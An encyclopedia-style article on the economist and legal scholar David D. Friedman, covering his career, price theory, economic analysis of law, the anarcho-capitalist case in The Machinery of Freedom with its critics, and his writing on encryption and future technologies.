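# David D. Friedman: economist, legal scholar and writer on future technologies

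## Who is David Friedman, and how did a physicist come to teach economics and law?

David Director Friedman (born 12 February 1945) is an American economist and legal scholar with a doctorate in theoretical physics. He retired from Santa Clara University School of Law in California in 2017 and is now professor emeritus there. His best-known book, *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), argues for anarcho-capitalism, the view that there should be no state and that private parties on a market should supply all services, including police, courts and law. He later wrote textbooks; *Future Imperfect* (2008), a study of future technologies; and *Legal Systems Very Different from Ours* (2019), a survey of past and present legal systems.

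Libertarians read Friedman for a defence of liberty and markets based on their results for people rather than on natural rights. This approach is called "consequentialist" in the biography published by the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Others read him to learn economics. In Five Books' *Books by David Friedman*, the economist Tim Harford recommended *Hidden Order* (1996) as an introduction to the subject and said that anyone who finishes it has covered a basic course in microeconomics.

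His parents were the economists Milton and Rose Friedman. In *Hidden Order* (1996), a C-SPAN television interview, he said he did not differ from them on economic theory. He did differ on politics, where his long-run ideal was "not a small but a zero government".

### From physics to economics to law

Friedman graduated from Harvard in chemistry and physics in 1965, then earned a master's degree in 1967 and a doctorate in 1971 at the University of Chicago. He has never taken a course for credit in economics or law, according to *David Friedman*, a short biography from the Foundation for Economic Education. But he audited part of an economics course at Harvard. He told C-SPAN that his family joked that Harvard would have failed him for giving the right answers.

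Friedman got an early lesson in political economy a year or two after college, when he spent a summer as an intern in Congress and worked on a fact book about state and local finance. He found that the peak of the baby boom was leaving school and starting work. For the next ten years there would be more taxpayers per schoolchild, so taxes could fall without cutting spending per pupil. His colleagues agreed that this was true and important, but they left it out because, he said, they wanted to show that state and local governments needed more money.

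By the early 1970s, Friedman was a postdoctoral fellow in physics at Columbia who had written a book on politics and economics and done some work on population economics. Julius Margolis, who ran a centre for the study of government at the University of Pennsylvania, had seen some of this work and offered him a fellowship if he wanted to change fields. In a memoir of his colleagues, Friedman writes only that he "decided to switch fields" after two years as a postdoctoral fellow. He says much more about the people who made the switch possible than about any dissatisfaction with physics.

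The Pennsylvania fellowship ran from 1973 to 1975, and he stayed a third year as a lecturer. He wrote his first article for an economics journal there, a theory of the size and shape of nations, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 1977. The subject brought him close to James Buchanan, an economist at Virginia Polytechnic Institute (VPI) who applied economic reasoning to political behaviour and later won the Nobel prize for it. Buchanan hired him as an assistant professor. Over four years Friedman taught nearly the whole economics curriculum, and he suspects that Buchanan planned it. He credits those courses with much of his conversion into an economist.

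Friedman then spent three years at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which did not offer him tenure. The chairman, Ed Leamer, told him that he could get tenure somewhere as good if he spent a few years writing on whatever topics were current in the journals. When Friedman asked whether Leamer would do that in his position, Leamer said no. The Independent Institute's *David D. Friedman* page also lists posts at Irvine, Tulane's business school and Cornell Law School. He turned to law in the mid-1980s, and held a fellowship at the University of Chicago Law School from 1986 to 1993 and again in 1994–95.

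Sources differ on how long Friedman taught law. Santa Clara Law's page *David D. Friedman* lists him on the law faculty from 2005 to 2017, but according to his Federalist Society biography, he retired after 23 years of teaching in a law school. In October 1996, he told C-SPAN that he was teaching second- and third-year law students at Santa Clara as well as undergraduates in its economics department, where RePEc, a database of economists' publications, still lists him. Counting back 23 years from 2017 gives 1994, when his last year at Chicago's law school began. Most likely, he counts that year and all his years of teaching law students at Santa Clara, and 2005 is when he formally joined the law faculty.

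### Price theory, for students and for everyone else

Price theory is the part of economics that explains choices, prices and their effects as the result of individuals pursuing their own goals. It is closely associated with the University of Chicago. *Chicago Price Theory* (2018), by Jaffe, Minton and colleagues, traces the university's doctoral course in the subject through Jacob Viner, Milton Friedman, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy. David Friedman contributed a university textbook to the tradition, *Price Theory: An Intermediate Text* (1986, second edition 1990).

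The theory assumes what economists call rationality, a term that people misunderstand. Friedman means that individuals have objectives and tend to take the actions that achieve them, not that they calculate or that their objectives are sensible. He also doesn't take their word for what their objectives are. In one of his teaching jokes, two economists walk past a Porsche showroom. One points at a car and says "I want that", and the other replies "Obviously not", because if the first economist wanted it, he would be walking in.

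*Hidden Order* covers the same kind of material for people who would not read a textbook. Friedman told C-SPAN that he wanted to do what an intermediate microeconomics course should do but usually does not, and to show that economics applies to marriage, crime, war and politics as much as to money.

One of his everyday examples is the choice of a checkout line or a traffic lane. If two cashiers each need two minutes per customer, and eight people stand in one line and four in the other, a newcomer saves eight minutes by joining the shorter line. Newcomers therefore keep joining it until the lines are equal. If one cashier works twice as fast, shoppers who notice will join that line until it is twice as long as the other, at which point the wait is the same in both. Paul Krugman and Robin Wells use the same mechanism in their Macmillan textbook to explain why shoppers rush to a newly opened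 supermarket register and the lines then become about equal in length. Rush-hour lanes behave similarly, since every car that moves from a slow lane to a fast one speeds up the slow lane and slows down the fast one.

A shopper with no special knowledge can therefore expect to gain little by hunting for the best line. Small differences between lines remain because switching is a nuisance and nobody can predict which customer will argue about a coupon. The *New York Times* reviewer, quoted on Writers' Representatives' *Hidden Order* page, liked how Friedman moves from traffic jams and grocery stores to the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that share prices already reflect what investors know. An obviously cheap share, like an obviously short line, does not last long.

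Cinema popcorn is a harder case because the theory seems to predict the wrong price. Friedman argues that the cinema's monopoly, which most people assume makes popcorn expensive, exists only after the customer has come in. Regular customers know what popcorn costs and consider it when deciding whether to buy a ticket. Suppose a bag costs one dollar to make and sells for five. A customer who would have paid three goes without, and two dollars of possible gain are lost. A cinema could come out ahead by selling popcorn at cost and adding the value of cheap popcorn to the ticket price, but cinemas don't do this. Friedman offers two possible explanations and a test that could decide between them, though he told C-SPAN he had not carried it out.

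Rational people may still end up badly off. Friedman's example is a line of spearmen facing a cavalry charge. If they all stand, most will probably live. But each man controls only himself. He is safer running if the others stand, and if they run, his only hope is to run first. So they all run, and the horsemen ride them down. Mises Daily's *Book Review* recounts a similar argument from the book about plea bargaining. Each defendant does better by accepting the prosecutor's offer, but if all of them refused, the prosecutor would not have the resources to try them all, and they would be better off as a group.

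The same reviewer writes from the perspective of the Austrian school, which stresses that value is subjective. He objects to Friedman's statement that price equals both the cost of production and the value to the user, and asks why anyone would trade if value equals price. The standard answer in price theory is that the equality holds for the last unit. A shopper who buys a dozen eggs values the twelfth at roughly its price and the first at a good deal more, and the difference between value and price is the gain from trade.

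### The armed robber and his victim

Economic analysis of law examines the incentives that legal rules create and whether their gains outweigh their losses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law*, this approach dominated American scholarship on private law for a time and arguably still does, though moral accounts have revived. Friedman told C-SPAN in 1996 that he planned to write a textbook on the subject because he was not entirely happy with those he had to teach from. His book *Law's Order* came out in 2000.

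He sets out his approach with an example in the first chapter, *What Does Economics Have to Do with Law?* In a state where the heaviest punishment is life imprisonment, someone proposes life sentences for armed robbers. A constitutional lawyer asks whether that is cruel and unusual, and a philosopher asks whether it is just. An economist points out that a robber could then kill his victim, who is a witness, without facing any additional punishment.

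Friedman makes the argument in words, but notation shows what it depends on. Let *p* be the robber's chance of conviction if he leaves the victim alive and *q* his chance if he kills him. Let *S* be the sentence for robbery and *M* the sentence for robbery with murder. Killing the victim lowers the robber's expected punishment whenever *qM* is less than *pS*. If the two sentences are equal, this happens whenever killing the witness makes conviction less likely. With *p* at 40 per cent and *q* at 30 per cent, the sentence for murder has to be more than a third heavier than the sentence for robbery to remove the incentive to kill. Where murder already carries the maximum sentence, the legislature can create that gap only by keeping the sentence for robbery down. The conclusion might not hold if police hunt murderers so much harder that *q* exceeds *p*, or if a lighter sentence for robbery leads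 to more robberies. The economist identifies a harm that the other two experts had missed, but this does not settle what the sentence should be.

Friedman treats the rest of the law the same way, by asking what people will do once they know the rule. Some American courts hold that every apartment must have certain features, such as heating or hot water, whatever the lease says. Because rents adjust, such a rule can hurt tenants as well as landlords. Suppose a required feature costs the landlord $50 a month, is worth $30 to the tenant, and raises the rent by $40. Each is then $10 a month worse off. If the feature were worth more to tenants than it cost, landlords would already be offering it and charging for it. Friedman adds that one can construct cases in which such a rule helps tenants, or even both sides, but he claims that nobody can judge the rule without looking at what happens to the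 rent.

American courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases but only a preponderance of the evidence in civil ones. Friedman explains the difference by what is lost when a court errs. A mistaken civil judgment gives money to the wrong person, but somebody still has it. When a criminal court hangs an innocent man, nobody gains what he loses. Because that kind of error is almost pure waste, it makes sense to spend more on avoiding it. The size of the penalty cannot be the whole reason for the higher standard, since most people would choose a week in jail over a million-dollar judgment.

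Friedman's background in physics shows in his view of legal education. He writes that a student who has learned classical mechanics and electromagnetism can tackle nearly any physics problem from before the twentieth century, and that a student who has mastered price theory is in a similar position in economics. But in his view, a law student who has mastered tort law, the law of civil injuries, must start again for criminal law. Friedman offers economics as the general theory that lawyers lack, and he expects them to resent it.

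In his *Recensión a 'Law's Order'* (2000), the Spanish law professor Pablo Salvador Coderch called the book probably the most stimulating introduction to the field in recent years and a brilliant successor to the standard treatise by the American judge Richard Posner. But he thought Friedman was unfair to game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, which the book mentions mainly to dismiss, and that this damaged the chapters on contracts and competition. He also disliked the treatment of justice. Friedman holds that justice is irrelevant to a surprising number of legal questions, and that nobody has an adequate theory of what makes a rule just. So he weighs a murderer's gains on the same scale as the victim's losses and concludes from the comparison that murder is bad. Salvador Coderch granted that this is correct economics but found it insufficient for a lawyer, because it takes people's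 tastes as given and ignores how they form and change. He also conceded that lawyers who appeal to morality are mostly avoiding the hard work of tracing consequences.

### How rational do people have to be?

All of this assumes that people behave more or less rationally, and Friedman knows that they often do not. In a passage of *Hidden Order* that the blog Conversable Economist reprints in *Rationality is an assumption I make about other people* (2017), he gives three reasons for assuming it anyway. If someone acts rationally half the time and at random otherwise, only the rational half is predictable. In a large crowd, random errors tend to cancel out. And in some settings the people who matter most, such as the heads of companies, hold their positions because they are good at what they do. He does not make the same assumption about himself. When a colleague asked why he had not bought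 a parking permit, he answered that having nowhere convenient to park made him more likely to cycle.

The serious objection comes from behavioural economics, which studies how people's choices depart from the rational model. Behavioural economists have found that people tend to err in the same direction, so their errors do not cancel out in a crowd, and an economist who knows the pattern can predict better than one who assumes rationality. Friedman (2010), in *David Friedman on Behavioral Economics*, called this an interesting and persuasive challenge to his argument, but he complained that the field has no theory of why people err in these ways and not others. Its supporters can explain any new result by adding another kind of irrationality, and they risk doing little more than summarising the data they already have.

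Friedman thinks evolution could supply the missing theory, and *Economics and Evolutionary Psychology* works through several cases. In one experiment, a professor gave mugs to a random half of the students and then let them trade. About half the mugs should have changed hands, but almost none did, because the typical owner wanted about twice what the typical buyer would pay. Friedman compares the owners to animals that fight harder for their own territory than for a neighbour's. Before there were courts, a person who overvalued what he held and would fight for it was a poor target for theft. Many people also prefer $1,000 today to $1,100 next week, yet prefer $1,100 in a year and a week to $1,000 in a year. Friedman argues that this was sensible for a hunter-gatherer, because a meal in hand was certain, while two promises of a meal a year away were about equally doubtful.

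This is a good answer to the charge that economists ignore the evidence, but it concedes more than Friedman acknowledges. Once he accepts that errors have patterns, he can no longer claim that those errors cancel out, and he has to check case by case whether one of them matters. In the case of the armed robber, if robbers heavily discount distant years, the difference between twenty years and life may have little effect on their decisions, and lowering the sentence for robbery would protect victims less than the arithmetic suggests. His complaint about unfalsifiable theories also applies to his own reasoning. When cinemas failed to sell popcorn at cost, he looked for a further rational explanation, though he did propose a test. Evolutionary explanations are also easy to invent after the fact. One of his own yields the prediction that men should care mainly about their rank among men, and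 women about theirs among women, but he says he does not know whether it is true.

Friedman is more confident about policy. He objects to making short-sighted workers save for old age through the state, because voters and politicians are short-sighted too, so the state will collect the money and spend it early. He is right that an economist who assumes citizens are foolish cannot assume governments are wise, but it does not follow that people are better off without compulsory saving. People who know their own weakness may want to limit their choices in advance. Friedman does this himself, reporting in *Law's Order* that he sometimes moves the bowl of potato chips out of reach.

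## What does The Machinery of Freedom argue, and how well does it answer its critics?

Friedman wrote most of *The Machinery of Freedom* between 1967 and 1973, while he was training and then working as a physicist. Harper and Row published it in 1973. For the second edition (1989), he left the original text almost unchanged and added eight chapters, including material on his moral views and medieval Iceland. The third edition (2014) has more on past legal systems, national defence and encryption.

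In The Machinery of Freedom, Friedman first proposes reforms that an existing government could adopt, such as selling the streets or giving parents tax-funded vouchers to spend at competing schools. He then describes a society with no government and no taxes, and therefore no vouchers. This apparent inconsistency puzzled some readers, and he explained in the 1989 preface that the reforms are first steps towards the stateless society.

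Friedman defines government as "an agency of legitimized coercion", meaning that people accept acts from it that they would call crimes if anyone else committed them. A private police force is not a government in this sense, so long as it claims no rights that its customers lack. If it arrests the wrong man, it owes him damages, as any private citizen would.

### A stolen television

In Friedman's example, a man comes home to find his television missing. He calls his protection agency, Tannahelp, a private firm that sells protection and settles disputes with rival firms by agreed arbitration. Tannahelp's camera has photographed Joe Bock carrying the set out of the door. An agent asks Joe to return it and pay ten dollars for the firm's trouble, but Joe denies everything. When the agent warns him that six large employees will collect the set in the morning, Joe replies that his own agency,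 Dawn Defense, will protect him from a break-in.

The novelist Ayn Rand, who wanted a minimal state, expected such firms to go to war. Friedman thinks they would go to an arbitrator instead, because fighting is expensive. If Tannahelp sends six men and Dawn sends eight, someone may get hurt, and both firms may have to pay their staff more for the risk. They would then have to raise their prices and would lose customers to a third firm. If the arbitrator finds Joe guilty, Dawn stands aside while Tannahelp collects the set. If he clears Joe, Tannahelp compensates both Joe and Dawn. Friedman adds that established agencies would sign contracts naming an arbitrator before any dispute arose.

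Thieves could set up their own protection agency, but Friedman thinks it would lose to the victims' agencies. Stolen goods are usually worth less to the thief than to the victim, so victims will spend more on stopping theft than thieves can spend on protecting it.

The agencies might also combine to form a government. Friedman considers this the more serious danger, and his answer depends on how many agencies there are. Two or three covering the whole United States could conspire, but if there were 10,000, the customers of any group that tried could hire another agency. He guesses that the number would be nearer 10,000 than three because, judging by existing police forces, an agency serving a million people would be far too big to be efficient. But 10,000 agencies make nearly 50 million pairs, and each pair would need an agreement. In practice they would have to share courts and standard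 contracts, as Friedman himself expects, and a group that controlled those could shut out newcomers. The industry could therefore become concentrated even if small patrol forces were the most efficient.

### Law as a product

In Friedman's scheme, courts produce and sell the law that the arbitrator applies. They compete on honesty, speed and the content of their rules, and each agency chooses courts whose law its customers want to live under. The result is polycentric law, in which several legal systems operate in the same territory.

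Customers of different agencies will sometimes want opposite rules. Suppose having a court with the death penalty is worth $20,000 a year to one agency's customers, and avoiding it is worth $40,000 to another's. The second agency pays the first agency $30,000 to accept a court without the death penalty. It then raises its own fees by $35,000 in total and keeps $5,000. The first agency cuts its fees by $25,000, which more than makes up for its customers' $20,000 loss, and also keeps $5,000.

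Friedman expects bargains like this to favour freedom, since people will usually pay more to run their own lives than others will pay to interfere. By his figures, American heroin addicts were spending over $2 billion a year on the drug, and nearly all of that expense was due to its being illegal. Everyone else could have matched that sum for about ten dollars each, which he thought they might pay. But people in places with few addicts could ban heroin locally for very little, and would have no reason to pay for a ban in New York, where a ban would cost each non-addict over $100 a year. He therefore predicted that heroin would be legal in New York and illegal in most other places.

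The philosopher Eric Mack reviewed the first edition for Reason in *The God of the Machinery* and doubted that such a market would produce libertarian law. He argued that if nearly everyone thought taxes and conscription were justified for vital public projects, the market would supply taxes and conscription too. He also pointed out that bargaining rewards extravagant demands. A puritanical agency could announce that it wanted to ban alcohol as well as heroin, then charge its rivals for dropping the idea. Friedman concedes the point about public opinion, since he says that a society that abhorred heroin strongly enough would ban it, but he has no comparable answer on extravagant demands.

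But a different argument in the book impressed Mack. Under a government, a good law benefits everyone, so no single voter has much reason to work for it, while an industry has good reason to work for a law that favours it. When people buy their law individually, someone who pays for a good law gets it.

A market in law gives more weight to people with more money. Friedman answers that the state already serves the poor badly and that a market would serve them better. Around 1970, American governments spent about $40 a head each year on police and courts, and he estimated that private protection of the same quality would cost $20. Many people in poor neighbourhoods, he wrote, lost more than that to thieves every year. But he got the $20 by halving the public figure, using his own rule of thumb that governments pay twice as much as anyone else for whatever they do, and not from the costs of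 any private police force. The $20 is also a national average, and an agency that insured its customers against theft would have to charge more where theft was common.

### Results or rights?

Most anarcho-capitalists of Friedman's generation argued from natural rights, and the economist Murray Rothbard was the best known of them. He held that people own their bodies, anything they are the first to use, and anything they acquire by agreement, so taxation is theft even when it does good. On this view, courts must respect libertarian rights, and a protection agency may stop a rival from enforcing anything else. Friedman instead leaves the content of the law to the agencies' customers.

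He argues from results partly because people disagree about justice, while nearly all think it good for people to be happy and prosperous. He also believes that economists know more about what works than philosophers know about what is just. In *Love, Trade, and Force*, a Reason piece for the book's fiftieth anniversary, Katherine Mangu-Ward recalls that he drew her in at nineteen by writing almost nothing about right and wrong, when she was tired of arguing about moral principles.

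In the 1989 chapters, Friedman attacks the natural-rights view. If property rights are absolute, a man who switches on a flashlight trespasses when its photons reach his neighbour's land, and he needs his neighbours' permission to breathe out. The same problem arises with flying a plane, which exposes everyone below to a small risk of death. He also argues that natural rights don't determine how much a court should make a thief pay. A member of one libertarian audience told him that a prominent libertarian had settled this at twice the value stolen, but nobody has yet given him a reason for that figure.

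In Friedman's best-known example, a madman is about to fire into a crowd, and the only rifle within reach to stop him belongs to a misanthrope who has forbidden anyone to use it. A strict believer in property rights has to hope that somebody takes the rifle, yet disapprove of the person who does.

Friedman is not a utilitarian either. He imagines a sheriff who can stop a mob from lynching three or four innocent suspects by framing one innocent man. Friedman would refuse to frame him, though he might do it to save a million lives. He would also steal a hundred-dollar device to stop an asteroid from killing everyone. So the label "consequentialist" fits his arguments for liberty better than his ethics.

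The economist Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard, set out to refute these chapters in *David Friedman and Libertarianism* (2011). He replied that the law does not concern itself with trifles such as photons and breath, and that libertarianism is a theory of law, not morality. The second reply handles the rifle example fairly well, because the crowd could be morally right to take the rifle and still owe its owner compensation. But the first reply requires someone to decide which invasions are trifling, and a principle that forbids all invasions doesn't help them do so.

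J. C. Lester, a libertarian philosopher who disagrees with both men, similarly concluded in *A Critical Commentary on Block 2011* that Friedman had found a real problem and that Block had not solved it. Lester's own solution is to choose whatever minimises the total burden that people impose on one another. This would permit lamps, because banning them would burden their owners far more than stray light burdens the neighbours. Friedman had already rejected a similar rule, that one should minimise total coercion, because it would forbid a theft needed to save the world from an asteroid, which coerces nobody. Friedman's argument is stronger, but he offers no general principle for deciding when rights should be overridden and relies instead on his intuitions about each case.

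### Iceland and other legal systems

Friedman argues from results, and his main historical evidence is Iceland between 930 and 1262. The legal scholar Tom W. Bell, in *Privately Produced Law*, calls it Friedman's favourite polycentric system and quotes his remark that "a mad economist" might almost have invented it.

Norwegian settlers began arriving in Iceland around 870, many to escape a king who had taken control of all of Norway. In 930 they agreed on a common legal system without a king. Their government had one employee, a part-time lawspeaker who memorised the law and recited a third of it each year. A chieftain's position was private property that he could sell, and his followers could leave him for another chieftain. Friedman notes in his article *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* that all Icelandic law was civil law in the sense that victims prosecuted their own cases.

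There were no police. If a man lost a case and refused to pay, the court declared him an outlaw, and after a few weeks the winner could legally kill him. A victim too weak to enforce a claim could sell it or give it to someone stronger, who would collect the damages and earn a reputation for enforcing claims. Even killers usually paid a fine, which Friedman puts at between 12.5 and 50 years of an ordinary man's wages. A killer who hid the killing counted as a murderer and lost the right to plead self-defence.

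The system broke down in about fifty years of feuding, and the Icelanders then accepted the rule of the king of Norway. One scholar counted roughly 350 violent deaths in the sagas covering that final period, or seven a year in a population of 70,000. That is one death a year for every 10,000 people, which Friedman compares to the American highway death rate of the 1980s. He suggests that growing concentration of wealth and power, the spread of monarchist ideas, or Norwegian interference may have caused the breakdown.

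Iceland shows that a society can enforce court judgments for three centuries without an executive. But, as Friedman acknowledges, it had a single legislature and a single court system, so it does not show that firms can supply competing systems of law. Private enforcement also worked only while no faction controlled anything close to half the fighting men, and Friedman's protection agencies would need much the same balance of power. The legal historian Włodzimierz Gogłoza, in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, agrees that Icelanders made and enforced law privately but criticises how modern anarchists have reconstructed the society.

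*Legal Systems Very Different from Ours* (2019), which Friedman wrote with Peter Leeson and David Skarbek, adds more cases. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, reviewed a draft, and the economist David Henderson picked out several cases from that review for Econlib. In eighteenth-century England, criminals paid their prosecutors to drop charges. Somali judges compete for customers and lose them if they give bad verdicts. The third edition of *The Machinery of Freedom* draws on some of the same research, and Phaneuf's notes on it list the Romanichal gypsies and traditional Jewish and Islamic law. Communities like the Romanichal make and enforce their own rules, but they live inside states that defend the territory, so they are weaker evidence that a society can do without a state.

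Private enforcement has also gone badly. In an online discussion, a Polish reader told Friedman about sixteenth-century Poland, where a nobleman who won in court had to enforce the judgment himself. Some powerful men received several orders of infamy and went on terrorising their neighbours until they offended someone stronger. Friedman's cases show that private enforcement can work, but he chose them because they were interesting, so they are weak evidence of how often it does.

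### Scott Alexander's objections

That discussion took place under Alexander's *Book Review: The Machinery Of Freedom* (2015), which he began by saying that Friedman had been very nice to him. The system delighted Alexander, and he wanted to see it tried "somewhere very far away from me". He listed ten objections that he had not seen Friedman rebut, though the book at least partly answers several.

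One critic worried that anyone could rob or murder people who didn't buy protection, and he expected many to go without it, as many Americans went without health insurance. Friedman's claim that protection would be cheap depends on a doubtful figure of $20. A better answer comes from Iceland. If victims can sell their claims, a penniless man who has been beaten up can sell his to someone who then has a reason to pursue the attacker. This works only if the attacker can pay and, in a murder, if the victim has family to sell the claim.

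Alexander also expected brinkmanship between agencies. War rarely benefits countries either, he wrote, but they threaten one another, build up their armies and sometimes fight. Friedman answers that agencies, unlike countries, do not hold territory. He imagines a world in which everyone lives in a trailer and can move abroad at no cost. If a French president announced conscription in that world, the whole population would be gone by the next day. Customers of a warlike agency could leave just as easily, without moving house.

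That is a good reason to expect few battles, but it does not rule out threats. An agency that wins concessions by seeming slightly mad, and never has to fight, gives its customers a better deal, so they have good reason to stay. This objection, the most damaging on Alexander's list, is close to what Mack said about extravagant demands four decades earlier. Friedman evidently did not think the question was settled, since the third edition discusses a possible threat to stability that he had not considered before.

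Some measures, such as streetlights and after-school programmes, reduce crime for a whole neighbourhood, and Alexander thought that nobody would pay for them voluntarily. Friedman accepts the problem but denies that government solves it. Alexander had written elsewhere that he knew of no loophole-free protection against externalities, the costs people impose on others, "besides government and things that are functionally identical to it". Friedman replied, according to the blog Cognitive Strain (2016), that the statement is still true without the quoted words. Henderson, responding to the review at Econlib, made the related point that voters who hand a problem to the government then have to monitor the government, and each has a reason to leave the monitoring to others. This shows that both systems fail, but not which fails more. For streetlights, at least, the group that has to agree is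 small.

Alexander suspected that protection agencies would gain by frightening people, or even causing crime, to sell more expensive plans. Friedman argues that competition would instead give them a reason to prevent crime. If one agency's customers lose ten dollars a year more to thieves than a rival's, it has to charge ten dollars less to keep them, and an agency that insures its customers pays for their losses directly. An agency caught committing crimes would also face its victims' agencies. This is a strong reply to the charge that firms would cause crime, but a weaker one to the charge that they would spread fear, because a customer can check an agency's prices more easily than the risk it warns of.

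Alexander was cautious mainly because nobody can foresee how an untried society will go wrong. He wrote that even many opponents of communism in the 1950s expected communist economies to do well. He also asked why a small government could not handle the few problems that need force. He found Friedman's answer in the book's remarks on American history, which describe how limited government did not stay limited. About 150 years after the Bill of Rights, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could regulate even the grain a farmer grew for use on his own farm. This history is a reason to distrust small government, but it does not make anarchy less risky. Alexander wanted to see experiments and believed Friedman did too.

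### The hard problem

Friedman calls national defence the hard problem because it is a public good, something a supplier must provide to a whole group or to nobody. His example is a dam that would protect every farm in a valley. Each farmer is tempted to let the others pay. A builder could offer a contract that takes effect only if every farmer signs, so that refusing means no dam. Or the builder could quietly buy most of the land, build the dam and resell the land at a higher price. Both methods get harder as the group grows, and easier the more the benefit exceeds the cost.

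In the United States, a unanimous contract to fund defence would need the agreement of 200 million people, and a single supporter of a foreign power could block it. Buying up the country would cost about $100 billion in estate agents' commissions alone. Friedman estimated, though, that a minimal defence would cost $20–40 billion a year and be worth about ten times that. He suggests raising money from charity, from selling passports, and from charging places such as Hawaii that a defence agency could choose not to defend. He also hopes that people would contribute out of the same sense of obligation that makes them tip waiters. But by his own figures, all American tips came to about $2 billion a year, at most a tenth of what was needed.

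His most inventive proposal begins with a state that has lost every function except defence. Because taxes are expensive to collect, the state sells tax exemptions to whole communities. The communities set up permanent funds to pay for the exemptions, and the funds eventually join together and take over defence.

If no alternative worked, Friedman would keep a tax-funded army. He wrote that he would rather pay taxes to Washington than to Moscow because "the rates are lower". Henderson (2009) admired him for arguing against his own position, but pointed out that Russia had since adopted a flat income tax of 13 per cent. Mack thought the chapter excellent, though perhaps too pessimistic. The third edition offers further ways for a stateless society to defend itself. Iceland's history gives little support here, since the country came under the Norwegian king despite the ocean between them.

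## How did he come to write about future technologies, and what did he predict?

In *The Machinery of Freedom*, Friedman asked how people could enforce agreements without a state. The internet made the question practical, because encryption could let people do business where no court could find them. In *Contracts in Cyberspace*, Friedman (2000) begins by noting that modern societies enforce contracts both publicly, through courts, and privately, mostly through reputation. If encryption weakens the courts, people have to rely more on reputation.

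An Independent Institute event for *Law's Order* featured Friedman's *Will Encryption Protect Privacy and Make Government Obsolete?*, and he debated the regulation of encryption with Ed Meese, a former US attorney general. In a 2005 article, "From Imperial China to Cyberspace", he connected the subject to his older interest in legal systems that developed outside the state.

### Contracts without courts

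Public-key encryption gives each user a pair of linked keys, one public and one secret. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can read it. The secret key also produces a digital signature that anyone can check with the public one. A trader can therefore prove, without revealing her name or what continent she lives on, that she is the same person who delivered on time last year. In a 2002 draft of *Future Imperfect*, his 2008 book on technology, Friedman describes one result as free speech "protected by the laws of mathematics".

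The same privacy can make a lawsuit impossible. In *Contracts in Cyberspace*, a chapter of the finished book, Friedman (2008) begins with a roofer who takes payment in advance and never does the work. Suing him is a nuisance, and suing someone online is a bigger one, partly because it is complicated to determine which law applies. A customer who does not know who the other party is cannot sue at all.

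The customer can still damage the trader's name. Suppose a good name earns its owner $500 a month more than a new one would, and building up another takes two years. Cheating then costs up to $12,000 in lost profit, so customers can fairly safely trust that trader with a $5,000 payment, but not with a $50,000 one. Friedman illustrates this with Marc Stiegler's novel *Earthweb*, whose hero keeps one honest online identity and one deliberately shady one. Halfway through an honest deal, the hero sees that he could collect the money and deliver nothing. He decides against it because his good name brought him the deal and he will want others like it.

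Reputation works only if outsiders can tell who broke the agreement, and they rarely have time to study a quarrel between strangers. Arbitration reduces what they need to know. If both sides named an arbitrator in the contract and one side ignored the ruling, outsiders have reason enough to avoid that side. Friedman's protection agencies settle disputes in much the same way, but they can also use force to recover property, such as a television.

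A contributor to the blog Financial Cryptography (2005) who had been through an arbitration conceded only that arbitration was attractive on paper. He also doubted formal rating systems, in which users wrote almost nothing but lavish praise. He found that reputations in the digital gold market came from mailing lists, blogs and personal contacts. This supports Friedman's view that reputation can police a market, but it poses a problem for the anonymous trade he envisaged, since gossip works best among people who know one another.

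Private enforcement also serves criminals. Friedman expected online archives to sell pirated works for a penny on the dollar, and agencies to hire out forgers and hit men under a trusted brand name. He also expected untraceable electronic cash to make money-laundering laws unenforceable. But encryption hides only messages and payments. Roofs and murder victims have physical locations, which leaves the state more to work with than the title of his talk suggests.

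### The cypherpunks and the Extropians

Some of Friedman's readers were already planning for this world. The cypherpunks, an online group that wanted to protect privacy with encryption, put *The Machinery of Freedom* on their recommended reading list. In *The Cyphernomicon*, the group's very long collection of questions and answers, May (1994) complained that almost nobody had written about "crypto anarchy" and pointed readers to "Vinge, Friedman, Rand, etc." Friedman credits "True Names", a story by the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, with the first discussion of online anonymity that he knows of.

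The *Cyphernomicon*'s entry on privately produced law includes the phrase "a la David Friedman" and mentions an experiment by the Extropians, a largely libertarian movement that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. They had tried several competing legal codes among themselves, without much success. This was a rare deliberate attempt to practise polycentric law, but a discussion group with little property at stake is a poor test of it.

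The Extropians had organised around *Extropy*, a magazine that the philosopher Max More founded and edited. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of its 17 issues from 1988 to 1996, shows that Rob Michels reviewed *The Machinery of Freedom* in issue 6 and that Tom Bell's "Privately Produced Law" appeared in issue 7. Later issues carried articles on electronic cash, nanotechnology and uploads, which are human minds copied into computers and run there. The index doesn't list Friedman as an author, but he used the work of people who wrote for the magazine. His 2002 draft describes Ralph Merkle's design for an artificial red blood cell and cites the economist Robin Hanson on wiretaps.

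In June 2001 the Extropy Institute held its Extro-5 conference in San Jose. A press release in the Foresight Institute's *Extro-5 Conference Coming in June* (2001) listed "cyberspace economist David Friedman" among the speakers, along with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the economist Hal Varian. One of the four themes was whether machine superintelligence was a threat or an opportunity. Reason's *Live from Extro-5* describes a panel on law and liberty where Nick Szabo explained contracts that enforce themselves, such as a car key that stops working when the buyer misses a payment. The article doesn't mention Friedman, but it reports that Kurzweil opened the conference with his forecasts for AI. Ten months later, Friedman used Kurzweil's estimate as the starting point for his own chapter on AI.

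### Future Imperfect

The book grew out of a seminar that Friedman taught for several years at Santa Clara's law school. In *Introduction*, Friedman (2008) writes that each Thursday the class discussed a technology that he was willing to argue, "at least for a week", could revolutionise the world. According to the draft, students emailed him the legal problems on Sunday, argued about them on Tuesday, and took up a new technology on Thursday.

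Friedman advises people to keep their goals but be ready to give up laws that no longer serve them. His first example is copyright. Once anyone could copy a $400 program onto a $1 disc, a government could enforce the law against individuals only by searching home computers and jailing teenagers. When a law becomes that hard to enforce, he writes, "the best solution is sometimes to stop enforcing it" and to look for other ways of paying authors. For example, a song might come inside software that charges ten cents per play. He knew that this kind of protection also fails. One early company sold a copy-protected program for copying protected disks, so another company sold a program solely to copy it.

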